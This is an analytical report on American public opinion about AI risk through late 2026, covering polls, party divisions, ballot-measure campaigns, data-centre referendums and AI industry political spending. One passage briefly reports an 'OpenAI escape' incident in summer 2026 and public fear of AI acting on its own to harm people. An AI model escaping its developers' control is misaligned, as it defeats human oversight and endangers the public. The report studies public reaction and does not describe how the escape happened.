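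| Survey | Share naming AI | Average rise per month since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.25 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.25 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.45 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | 1.25 points |

Because the samples are small, the latest rise of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the true pace could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 points a month, so it is less certain that awareness is growing faster than before. The Observatory calls this conclusion speculative and says some participants didn't take all its questions seriously.

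People who name AI also don't necessarily expect extinction. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, answers to the question reflect the considerations that come to mind most easily. One person might name AI because of a story in that morning's news. Another might think AI is quite dangerous but leave it out because nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change seem more likely.

Pew asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues a trend that began in November 2021, when 37% were more concerned. The share was 38% in December 2022, jumped to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has hardly moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. This stability is the best sign that concern can last, because anyone interested could hear the sceptics' case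 during those three years. However, people can be concerned about AI in daily life without thinking of extinction.

Rethink Priorities found a similar plateau in its tracking survey, Pulse. Worry about AI's effects on people's lives and on society was higher in 2024 than in 2023, but it barely changed between the first wave (July to September 2024) and the second (February to April 2025). The share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%. In the second wave, 56% of people worried only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, but thought a major event could change that.

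Getting used to AI doesn't seem to reassure everyone. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may also follow AI news more closely, so using the tools may not be what worries them. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that young adults have become more worried about AI and less excited about it.

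Another poll suggests the plateau had ended by the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's finding that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Pew's figure rose by only 2 points over roughly the same period. The answer options may explain part of the difference. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, so someone who moves from excited to that middle answer doesn't add to the concerned group. Quinnipiac's question has no middle answer, so the same person might choose "more harm".

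### The warnings of September 2026 and the reply

In the summer of 2026, the public learned of the OpenAI escape that horrified many people in the Engagious focus groups. More warnings followed in early September. Landymore (2026) describes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* how a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea.

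People heard objections at about the same time, some from the president. Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). After meeting technology leaders at the White House in late September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed a slowdown because it might give China an advantage.

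In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). In the same poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

Other September polls found widespread fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain it could. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

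The Politico poll also tested the objection that the warnings are hype, which did not appear in the comments Rethink Priorities collected in 2023. A substantial minority, 26%, agreed that AI leaders were issuing warnings as a marketing stunt.

The share of people who seem worried depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned about human survival with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about various dangers, and 33% called human extinction a "high risk". These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be somewhat concerned without calling the risk high.

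Voters who expected AI to cause human extinction were also barely more likely than others to treat it as a political priority, at least before the summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% expected extinction and ranked AI that high. That is about 7% of the voters who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else.

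### Whether September changed opinion, and for how long

To show that the September warnings increased concern, pollsters needed results from the same question asked before the warnings, which few had. A single poll can't show an increase, even if it finds high concern.

| Question | Before | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% |
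| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but the rise could be due to chance. A poll of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4 points. The Quinnipiac University Poll describes its own result as little changed.

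Neither question is about AI catastrophe, and both could miss a change in how afraid people were. A person who already expected more harm than good in March could have become far more frightened by September and still given the same answer. YouGov's reports from September suggest a larger change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both describe growing concern.

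Pollsters would have to repeat a September question in November or later to show whether any rise lasted. The ABC poll can't show this because Ipsos conducted it on 9–13 October, only about a month after the warnings, and asked different questions. It found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, so the public was still negative about AI, but it doesn't show whether people had become more or less negative since September.

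The Reuters/Ipsos question is a good candidate, because it has a history of regular use. One repeat of the usual size would still settle little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 39% back to 36%, each poll would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.375 × 0.625 / 0.03² ≈ 4,100 people

while the September poll had 1,277. Pooling several months on each side of September would get round this problem, at the cost of blurring any rise that lasted only a few weeks.

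### What steady totals can hide

The share of people choosing "more harm than good" in Quinnipiac's polls fell from 55% to 53% between March and September. As few as 2% of the public could have changed their answer, or as many as 92%, if 47% dropped "more harm than good" and 45% adopted it. The true figure is surely between these extremes, but it can't be estimated from the two totals alone.

Comparisons between surveys of different people can also be mistaken for evidence about how individuals changed. Rethink Priorities calculated a "probability of superiority" of 0.59 between April 2023 and early 2025. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey is more worried than a randomly chosen person from the earlier one, with ties usually counting as half. Because the surveys questioned different people, the figure doesn't show how many individuals became more worried,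 although Rethink Priorities' report describes it as meaning that about 59% of adults would report more worry than they would have in 2023. If a tenth of the population had become very worried and nobody else had changed, the measure would still rise.

A panel study avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a randomly recruited panel about AI in February and March 2026 (*AI Topline*, 2026), and again in June and July. *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the second survey had also taken the first. For any question it asked both times, the center can therefore count how many of them switched in each direction.

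Even that count would mix real changes of mind with careless answers. A third survey of the same people would help separate the two, because researchers could then apply Converse's test of whether second answers predict third answers better than first answers do. A third survey after September 2026 would also show whether the warnings alarmed the same people who had been worried in the spring.

### How new events can keep concern high

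A rough calculation shows how a steady flow of events could keep concern high even though the effect of each one fades. Suppose one alarming event a month raises concern by 5 points, and 39% of any rise remains a month later, as in the first British chatbot study. Concern just after each event will settle at

5 / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 8.2 points above its original level

and will drop to about 3.2 points above it just before the next event. A pollster who asked at the same time each month would see a flat line and might conclude that opinion had hardened. With two such events a month, concern would vary between about 8.3 and 13.3 points above its original level. But if the events stopped, a rise of 8.2 points would shrink to 1.2 within two months and to half a point within three.

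Concern about AI has stayed flat in Pew's polls since 2023. People may have formed an opinion that year and kept it, or steady unsettling news may have kept renewing worry that would otherwise have faded. Both explanations predict the same poll results as long as such news continues. A long period without it would distinguish them, but there hasn't been one in 2026.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

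Public alarm about a technology can fade when a frightening event leaves the news, as happened with nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Pew found that American support for expanding nuclear power fell from 47% in October 2010 to 39% in the days after the accident, then rose to 44% a year later. Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear energy as a source of electricity both a few days before the accident and a year after it.

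US support for nuclear energy later fell further without another disaster. By 2016 only 44% of people in Gallup's poll favoured it, and Gallup linked the decline to low fuel prices. Everyday economic conditions seem to have affected opinion at least as much as the meltdowns did.

In Japan the fear lasted much longer. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper regularly asked people whether Japan should restart the reactors shut down after the accident, and opponents outnumbered supporters for about a decade. Supporters first became a majority in February 2023, by 51% to 42%, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. Japanese people had lived with evacuations, closed towns and a long clean-up, whereas most Americans had only watched the accident on television.

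Most people experienced the OpenAI incident more as Americans experienced Fukushima. It was alarming, but it happened to somebody else and did not change their daily lives. If the comparison holds, any concern it added could largely disappear within a year. An AI incident that did serious damage near people's homes might have an effect closer to Fukushima's effect in Japan. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear accidents are rare, while AI keeps changing and could produce new incidents every few months.

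A brief period of fear can also have permanent results if a government acts during it. Germany decided within months of Fukushima to close all its reactors. When the last ones shut in April 2023, 59% of Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the closure was a mistake.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

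Pew's question about concern and excitement shows a similar reversal. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned from 2021 onwards, but the parties were level in June 2025 (prorevnews, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). A year later, Democrats were more likely to be mainly concerned, by 7 points. The share of all respondents who were mainly concerned barely changed from 2023 to 2026, so that figure alone doesn't show the change in who was worried.

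Other surveys from 2026 also show a gap between the parties. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on* reports one in March, before the summer's events. In late September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Labow (2026) gives the figures by party in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
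|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42%* | 45%* | −3 |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61%* | 44%* | 17 |
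| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70%† | 60%† | 10 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

*Liberals and conservatives. †People who voted for Kamala Harris and for Donald Trump in 2024.

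Only the repeated questions from Pew and YouGov measure change, since the other polls differ in wording and in how they group people. It is also unclear when the party gap opened. Rethink Priorities already found Democrats more worried than Republicans in early 2025, but Clearer Thinking found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI in data from October 2025.

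Most of the rise in the share of liberals who are worried, from 42% to 61%, probably came from liberals who became more worried. Part of it could have come from worried people who began to call themselves liberals, which would raise the share without anyone becoming more afraid. But for this to explain the whole rise, about 49 people, all of them worried, would have had to join for every 100 existing liberals. American political identities don't shift that fast.

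The conservative figures are more relevant to whether concern lasts. The share of conservatives who worried about AI ending humanity fell by only one percentage point over three years, even as the sceptical case gained powerful supporters, including a Republican president. This suggests that concern is durable, although the counterarguments may have reduced worry and new incidents may have restored it. Conservatives might also have become more worried, as liberals did, if leaders they trusted had joined in the warnings.

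The parties differ most where AI touches an older dispute. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a 30-point gap. The gap was 13 points on whether people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, an issue with no obvious party history. Labow likewise reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but the parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

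### How party cues change minds

A party cue can change people's opinions without giving them an argument. Most people don't have time to study most policies, so they rely on politicians who usually share their values. Someone who trusts a party leader on taxes and immigration may reasonably assume that the leader is right about AI too. But they may then adopt the leader's position without ever considering whether it fits their values.

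Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) showed how strongly party labels can affect opinion. Cohen gave American students a proposed welfare programme that was either generous or strict. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When the students learned which party supported the programme, they tended to side with their own party, and the content made almost no difference. They denied that the label had influenced them, but thought it would influence other people.

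Donald Trump had expressed both liberal and conservative views on the same issues, so in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. The effect was greatest among people who knew less about politics and those who identified strongly as Republicans.

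Party cues matter less when people know what a policy would do. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock found that people who read a proper description of a policy responded to its content at least as much as to the parties' positions. Most voters never see such a description of an AI bill, so party cues could influence them more than they influenced Bullock's participants.

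These studies were about policies, and people may respond differently to a leader's claim about a danger. The closest evidence on AI, the drop in Democratic support during the joint poll on SB 1047, is only suggestive.

Trump's hostility to the warnings could have produced the gap between the parties in two ways. Republicans may have dismissed the danger because he did, or Democrats may have taken it more seriously because he dismissed it. The YouGov trend fits the second explanation better, because liberals' views changed and conservatives' didn't. But if events would otherwise have alarmed everyone, Trump's position could have kept conservatives' concern from rising. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning respondents to read Trump's "hoax" remark, the same remark without his name, or no remark, then asking them all how likely AI catastrophe is. Comparing the first two groups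 would separate the influence of the speaker from that of the claim.

So far, the cue has not erased Republican concern. In September, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and 44% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but that the share of them with at least some trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year.

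One reason may be that people get conflicting political signals. Musk, who is popular with many Republicans, endorsed a slowdown that Trump opposed. Neither party has a clear reputation on the issue, either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. If the parties take clearer sides, many people who have so far judged AI for themselves will have a party position to follow.

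## What opposition campaigns did to popular ballot measures

In about half of American states, citizens can put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. Opponents then have months to argue against it, often with a large advertising budget, and the vote shows how many people still want it. Some very popular proposals have lost their majority during the campaign, while others have kept it. Most of the evidence comes from issues other than AI, because the measures closest to AI in November 2026 concerned local data centres, not the safety of AI systems.

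### Labels on genetically engineered food

California's Proposition 37 would have required labels on genetically engineered food. In September 2012, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour and 25% against. A month later, support had fallen to 44%, with 42% against, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Poll*. On 6 November, 51.4% of voters rejected the measure.

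*Big setback for right to know about GM foods* (Food Safety News, 2012) reports that opponents had $45.6 million, with Monsanto the largest donor, and supporters had $8.9 million. According to UC Davis School of Law (2012), opponents said that labelling would add $400 a year to a family's grocery bills, invite "shakedown lawsuits" and exempt favoured industries. They also disputed that the food was unhealthy, but their ads were mostly about costs and contradictions in the measure, so a voter could agree with the ads and still distrust genetically engineered food.

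McFadden and Lusk (2013) tested the campaign ads in *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*. Five weeks before the election, they randomly assigned 1,003 Californians to watch one of the two television ads then available. The opposing ad criticized the measure's exemptions. The supporting ad reminded viewers of the tobacco industry's deceptions and suggested that Monsanto was no more trustworthy than tobacco companies.

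| Ad | Planned to vote Yes before | Switched from Yes to No | Switched from No to Yes | Planned to vote Yes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 375 of 503 (75%) | 95 | 16 | 296 (59%) |
| Supporting | 381 of 500 (76%) | 38 | 36 | 379 (76%) |

The opposing ad cut support by almost 16 percentage points, while the supporting ad had no net effect. Yet the supporting ad was not obviously less convincing, since it won over 30% of the people who had planned to vote No (36 of 119), while the opposing ad won over 25% of those who had planned to vote Yes. There were just far fewer No voters to win over than Yes voters to lose. Some of the switching may also have been careless answering, which McFadden and Lusk could not estimate because everyone saw an ad.

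Before showing the ads, the researchers had asked the 756 supporters whether they would still vote Yes if the measure raised food costs by a stated amount, between 5% and 25%. Only 388 said they would, which is 39% of the whole sample. A few minutes later, after showing an ad, the researchers asked the whole sample the ordinary question again, and 67% chose Yes. Most of the people who had dropped their support returned once the question no longer mentioned a price. They had apparently treated the cost as hypothetical. To keep them from returning, an opposition campaign would have had to convince them that the cost was real, which may be why opponents gave a figure as exact as $400.

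Voters' response to a cost argument also depends on who pays. East County Magazine's *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods* (2012) reports that most voters in the September poll by USC and the Los Angeles Times still supported labelling after hearing what it might cost the state government.

### A carbon fee in Washington

Washington's Initiative 1631 (I-1631), in 2018, would have charged large polluters for their carbon emissions and spent most of the money on clean energy. Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018) describes an early October poll that found 50% in favour and 14% undecided. Oil companies then paid for most of a $31.5 million campaign against the measure, about twice the $15.6 million that supporters raised. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Voters reject carbon fee in I-1631*, the opposing ads stressed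 gasoline prices, utility bills and the exemption of some polluting industries.

On election night, 43.7% had voted Yes. Even if every undecided voter in the October poll had chosen No, the measure would have tied. So either some declared supporters changed their minds or stayed at home, or the poll had overstated support.

*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) estimated that Washington's campaigns reduced support for a carbon tax by 20 percentage points. The estimate rests on a comparison with other states, in which Washington residents were about as favourable as other Americans to other environmental policies but 20 points less favourable to a carbon tax (Washington Research Council, *Based on Washington's experience, a carbon tax probably wouldn't pass by initiative*). It covers the effect of the whole campaign, including the supporters'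 own ads and the realisation that the tax might actually happen, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the opponents' arguments.

Resistance to higher energy prices explained the opposition in the average precinct, while ideology explained 90% of the variation in votes between precincts. Both findings can be true because fear of higher bills could lower support by a similar amount everywhere, and support would still be much higher in liberal areas than in conservative ones.

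Washington had already rejected a different carbon tax in 2016, one that would have returned the revenue through cuts to other taxes, a design conservatives preferred. Its opponents spent a little over $3 million and its supporters less than $1.5 million. In 2018 each side spent about ten times as much, and the Yes vote was slightly higher. Climate XChange's *It's Ideology, Stupid* (2019) calculates that the Yes vote rose by 3.4 points in the more liberal precincts and fell by 0.7 points in the more conservative ones. The tenfold increase in opposition spending did not bring a heavier defeat, perhaps because supporters' spending had grown just as fast.

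Dislike of taxes may have mattered more than either campaign. Three academics argue in the University of Washington's *Why did I-1631 fail?* (2018) that voters resist new taxes, especially when the benefits seem to go to people outside their own community. The ballot called I-1631 a fee, but opponents successfully presented it as a tax, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Why Carbon Taxes Are So Hard To Pass*.

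### Background checks in Maine and Nevada

Money explains the votes on gun background checks much less well. In national polls around 2016, more than 80% of Americans wanted checks on all gun buyers. In November 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on extending checks to most private sales. Only 48% of Maine's voters said Yes, and Nevada's measure passed with just over 50%. Supporters outspent opponents in both states. Most of the supporters' money came from the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, and the National Rifle Association led the opposition. Opponents argued that the rules would burden law-abiding people who sold or lent a gun to a friend, and would not stop criminals.

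A September poll in Maine put support at about 60%, so the last weeks of campaigning can account for roughly 12 points of the gap between the national polls and the result. More than 20 points of the gap already existed in September. Gun ownership is common in Maine, and voters there were considering a particular law with its own rules about loans and gifts, while the national polls had asked about a principle.

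Washington state was an exception. It passed a similar background-check measure in 2014 with 59% of the vote, a comfortable majority but still much smaller than the one in national polls.

### Measures that kept their lead

People remember these cases partly because a large majority shrank or vanished, but not every opposition campaign had that effect. In 2016, tobacco companies spent about $70 million opposing Proposition 56, a California cigarette tax of $2 a pack, and 64% of voters approved it. Four years earlier, the companies had narrowly defeated a smaller tax with a similar campaign. Voters have also approved almost every state minimum wage increase on the ballot since the late 1990s, despite warnings that it would destroy jobs.

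California's Proposition 2, which in 2008 required more room for farm animals, won 63% of the vote, about what summer polls had suggested. *Media Advertising And Ballot Initiatives* reports an experiment with that campaign's ads, in which the supporting ads raised the price people would pay for cage-free eggs by more than the opposing ads lowered it. This is the reverse of what McFadden and Lusk found. It suggests that opposing ads don't always have the larger effect, although willingness to pay for eggs is only a stand-in for a vote.

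David Magleby's *Direct Legislation* (1984) described three patterns in California polls on ballot measures: opinion barely moved during the campaign, voters stayed uncertain until late, or an early majority reversed. Proposition 37 clearly fits the third pattern. The cigarette tax and the minimum wage were familiar subjects on which many people already had a view, and most voters could expect someone else to pay.

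The effect of money is hard to judge from results alone, because campaigns decide how much to spend partly by how they expect the vote to go. Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn't Pass* (2018) blames the carbon fee's defeat partly on the $31 million that oil companies spent against it. Its point that no Washington initiative had ever succeeded against so much cash isn't evidence of money's effect, because none had ever faced so much. Money can also pass a measure. In one of the article's examples, Costco and other large shops spent $20 million in 2011 on an initiative to let them sell liquor, and won.

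Earlier researchers had generally found that money spent opposing a ballot measure worked better than money spent supporting it. In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), Rui de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser argued that supporting money only looked weaker because supporters spend more when their measure is in trouble. After allowing for this in Californian measures from 1976 to 2004, they found that money on either side had a substantial effect. Their results suggest that the contest over Proposition 37, whose supporters had a fifth of their opponents' funds, was unusually unequal, and that a well-funded campaign for the same idea might have won.

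### Persuasion, caution and soft support

In the ad experiment, counterarguments changed some people's voting intentions on Proposition 37. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz* quotes one voter who looked into the issue because of the ads and decided that farmers should not face more regulation. But McFadden and Lusk measured intentions immediately after a single ad, and the effects of ads fade quickly, so opponents probably needed to keep advertising until election day.

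After the ads eroded support, caution among undecided voters seems to have defeated the measure. In the October poll, 14% of voters were undecided. If everyone else kept to their choice, the final count implies that the undecided voters split about two to one against the measure (9.4 points to 4.6). An even split would have passed it by 51% to 49%. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points, so this estimate is rough, but it fits the idea that unsure voters prefer to leave the law as it is. A campaign against a measure can therefore win their votes by leaving them in doubt, without convincing them that the proposal is bad.

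Differences between poll respondents and voters explain less here. McFadden and Lusk's online sample showed 75% support for the measure in the same month that the telephone poll showed 61%, mostly because the online figures had no undecided group. Without its undecided voters, the telephone poll would have shown 71%. Restricting the online sample to people who planned to vote made almost no difference.

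Polls can also exaggerate a collapse in support. WBUR's *First in nation GMO measure may be killed by big food* (2012) reports that a poll by Pepperdine University and the California Business Roundtable found only 39% in favour of Proposition 37 about a week before the vote. Nearly 49% then voted Yes. The Los Angeles Times' *Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds* notes that the Pepperdine pollsters had people read arguments from both sides before answering. That may have exposed them to more of the opposing case than ordinary voters encountered.

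The remaining possibility is that much of the early support was never firm. Someone who likes the idea of food labels may say Yes to a pollster without having considered any reason to say No. In that case, the campaign prompted people to form an opinion more than it reversed one.

### The factory-farming comparison

Sceptics of AI polls sometimes point to surveys on factory farming. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank, found that almost half of American adults supported banning it, although most of them presumably ate its products. Researchers who later repeated the survey found support close to 15%. Results in actual votes have been closer to the lower figure. In 2024, 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms, and 64% of voters in Denver rejected a ban on slaughterhouses. Berkeley, which had no factory farms, passed a ban on them the same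 day.

One reply is that banning factory farming would take away something most respondents buy every week, whereas a pause in AI development would take away nothing obvious. People may also be embarrassed to defend factory farming to a pollster because it has a bad reputation. There is less reason to expect such embarrassment about AI, and a brief check found no sign of bias in either direction.

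The reply is persuasive about the size of the gap, but Proposition 37 shows the risk of relying on it. Food labels also seemed to cost voters nothing until opponents put a price on them. Opponents of an AI law could similarly say that it would eliminate jobs or make popular services more expensive. In the joint poll on SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, 62% were in favour and 25% against, almost exactly the figures for Proposition 37 six weeks before it lost. An AI safety measure wouldn't necessarily lose, since the poll's respondents had already read some of the arguments against the bill, but a lead of that size is not enough to predict a win.

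### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the data centres (Stanciuc (2026), *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data-centre development (Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

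The margins were often very large. In an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said the city council should not approve data centres, and in four other Illinois townships the share was between 74% and 83% (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

These results show that hostility to data centres affects votes as well as poll answers, but they provide much less evidence about alarm over AI catastrophe. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters talked about energy bills, land use and the local economy. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Worry about household bills had hurt Washington's carbon fee, but here it helped supporters of restrictions.

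Voters' caution probably also helped supporters of the restrictions, because keeping a data centre out leaves a town as it is, while Proposition 37 and I-1631 asked voters to accept something new. Citizens had also started more than half of the measures, presumably in places where they expected to win. Without early polls or spending totals for these towns, nobody can tell whether support for restrictions survived a strong opposing campaign or never faced one.

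An NBC News exit poll found that 56% of voters nationally considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the spring poll that Jain described, 6% had ranked AI among their top two issues. The summer's events may have made AI matter more to voters, but the two questions are too different to measure a change. People more readily call something a major factor when asked about it directly than rank it above the economy or health care. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill could have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

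### What AI money bought in 2026

The AI industry's main political spending was on candidate races. Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million to support AI or its regulation in races for 68 seats in Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

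Their biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hardly evidence that voters had turned against AI rules. It also doesn't show that the larger budget wins, since Bores lost even though his side had nearly twice as much.

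Leading the Future then became more careful, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

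A political committee's win rate overstates its influence when it backs safe candidates. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White also found that most of the money crypto and AI committees together put into competitive races went to losing candidates.

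Party could explain much of the pattern in these defeats. Democrats had a good night in general, and in the closest races most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the pro-regulation network supported. Some people close to the campaign instead read the defeats as a public verdict on the industry's arguments. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors corporate political spending, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems "no one asked for".

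No published study has measured whether the ads changed what anyone thought about AI. Measuring that would have required randomising the advertising, as Rick Perry's campaign did in Texas.

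## Why policies with majority support are often not enacted

Voters can pass a ballot measure themselves, but most other laws must pass a legislature and can be vetoed by an executive. In the United States, many policies with majority support fail in this process. The absence of an AI law is therefore weak evidence that the public never really wanted one.

### How often majorities get their way

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated how many people in each American state supported each of 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, health care and education, and compared the results with the state's laws. State law matched majority opinion only about half the time.

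Other counts are somewhat higher. *Popular Control of Public Policy* (Matsusaka) found that states chose the majority's policy 59% of the time on ten high-profile issues. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with the results of later referendums on those laws. The legislators voted with the majority in their own district 66% of the time. Opponents forced all 33 laws to a public vote, so the figure for ordinary laws is probably higher.

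Public opinion can influence policy even when policy matches the majority only about half the time. Lax and Phillips found that states were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it. If a state adopted every policy with at least 70% support and no others, opinion would decide every outcome, yet each policy with between 50% and 70% support would count as a mismatch.

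In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) shows that a proposed policy change is more likely to happen when more of the public supports it. He collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 proposed changes and checked whether each one happened within four years.

| Share of the public in favour | Share of changes that happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 11% |
| 20% (estimate from a fitted curve) | 19% |
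| 80% (estimate from a fitted curve) | 43% |
| At least 80% (240 proposals) | 48% |
| At least 90% | 60% |

Large majorities are much better at stopping new policies than at getting them enacted. When at least 80% of people wanted a change, they got it less than half the time, but when only 20% wanted one, the change failed to happen about 81% of the time.

If AI proposals fared like these, the independent safety standards that 86% of people supported in the Quinnipiac University Poll would have roughly an even chance of becoming federal policy within four years. The comparison is loose because the parties in Congress have moved further apart since 2002 and because a poll question about "standards" is vaguer than most of the proposals Gilens studied.

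### Whether only the rich are heard

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Gilens and Benjamin Page, offers a gloomier interpretation based on the same proposals. It uses one statistical model to compare the influence of people with average incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and interest groups. The estimated effect of average citizens' preferences was close to zero (0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups). If that is right, public alarm about AI can change the law only when wealthier people or lobbyists share it.

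Critics have found serious problems with this result. The two income groups mostly want the same policies, so it is hard to tell whose wishes politicians are following. Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent. In more than a fifth of those simulations, Gilens and Page's method wrongly estimated that average citizens had essentially no influence.

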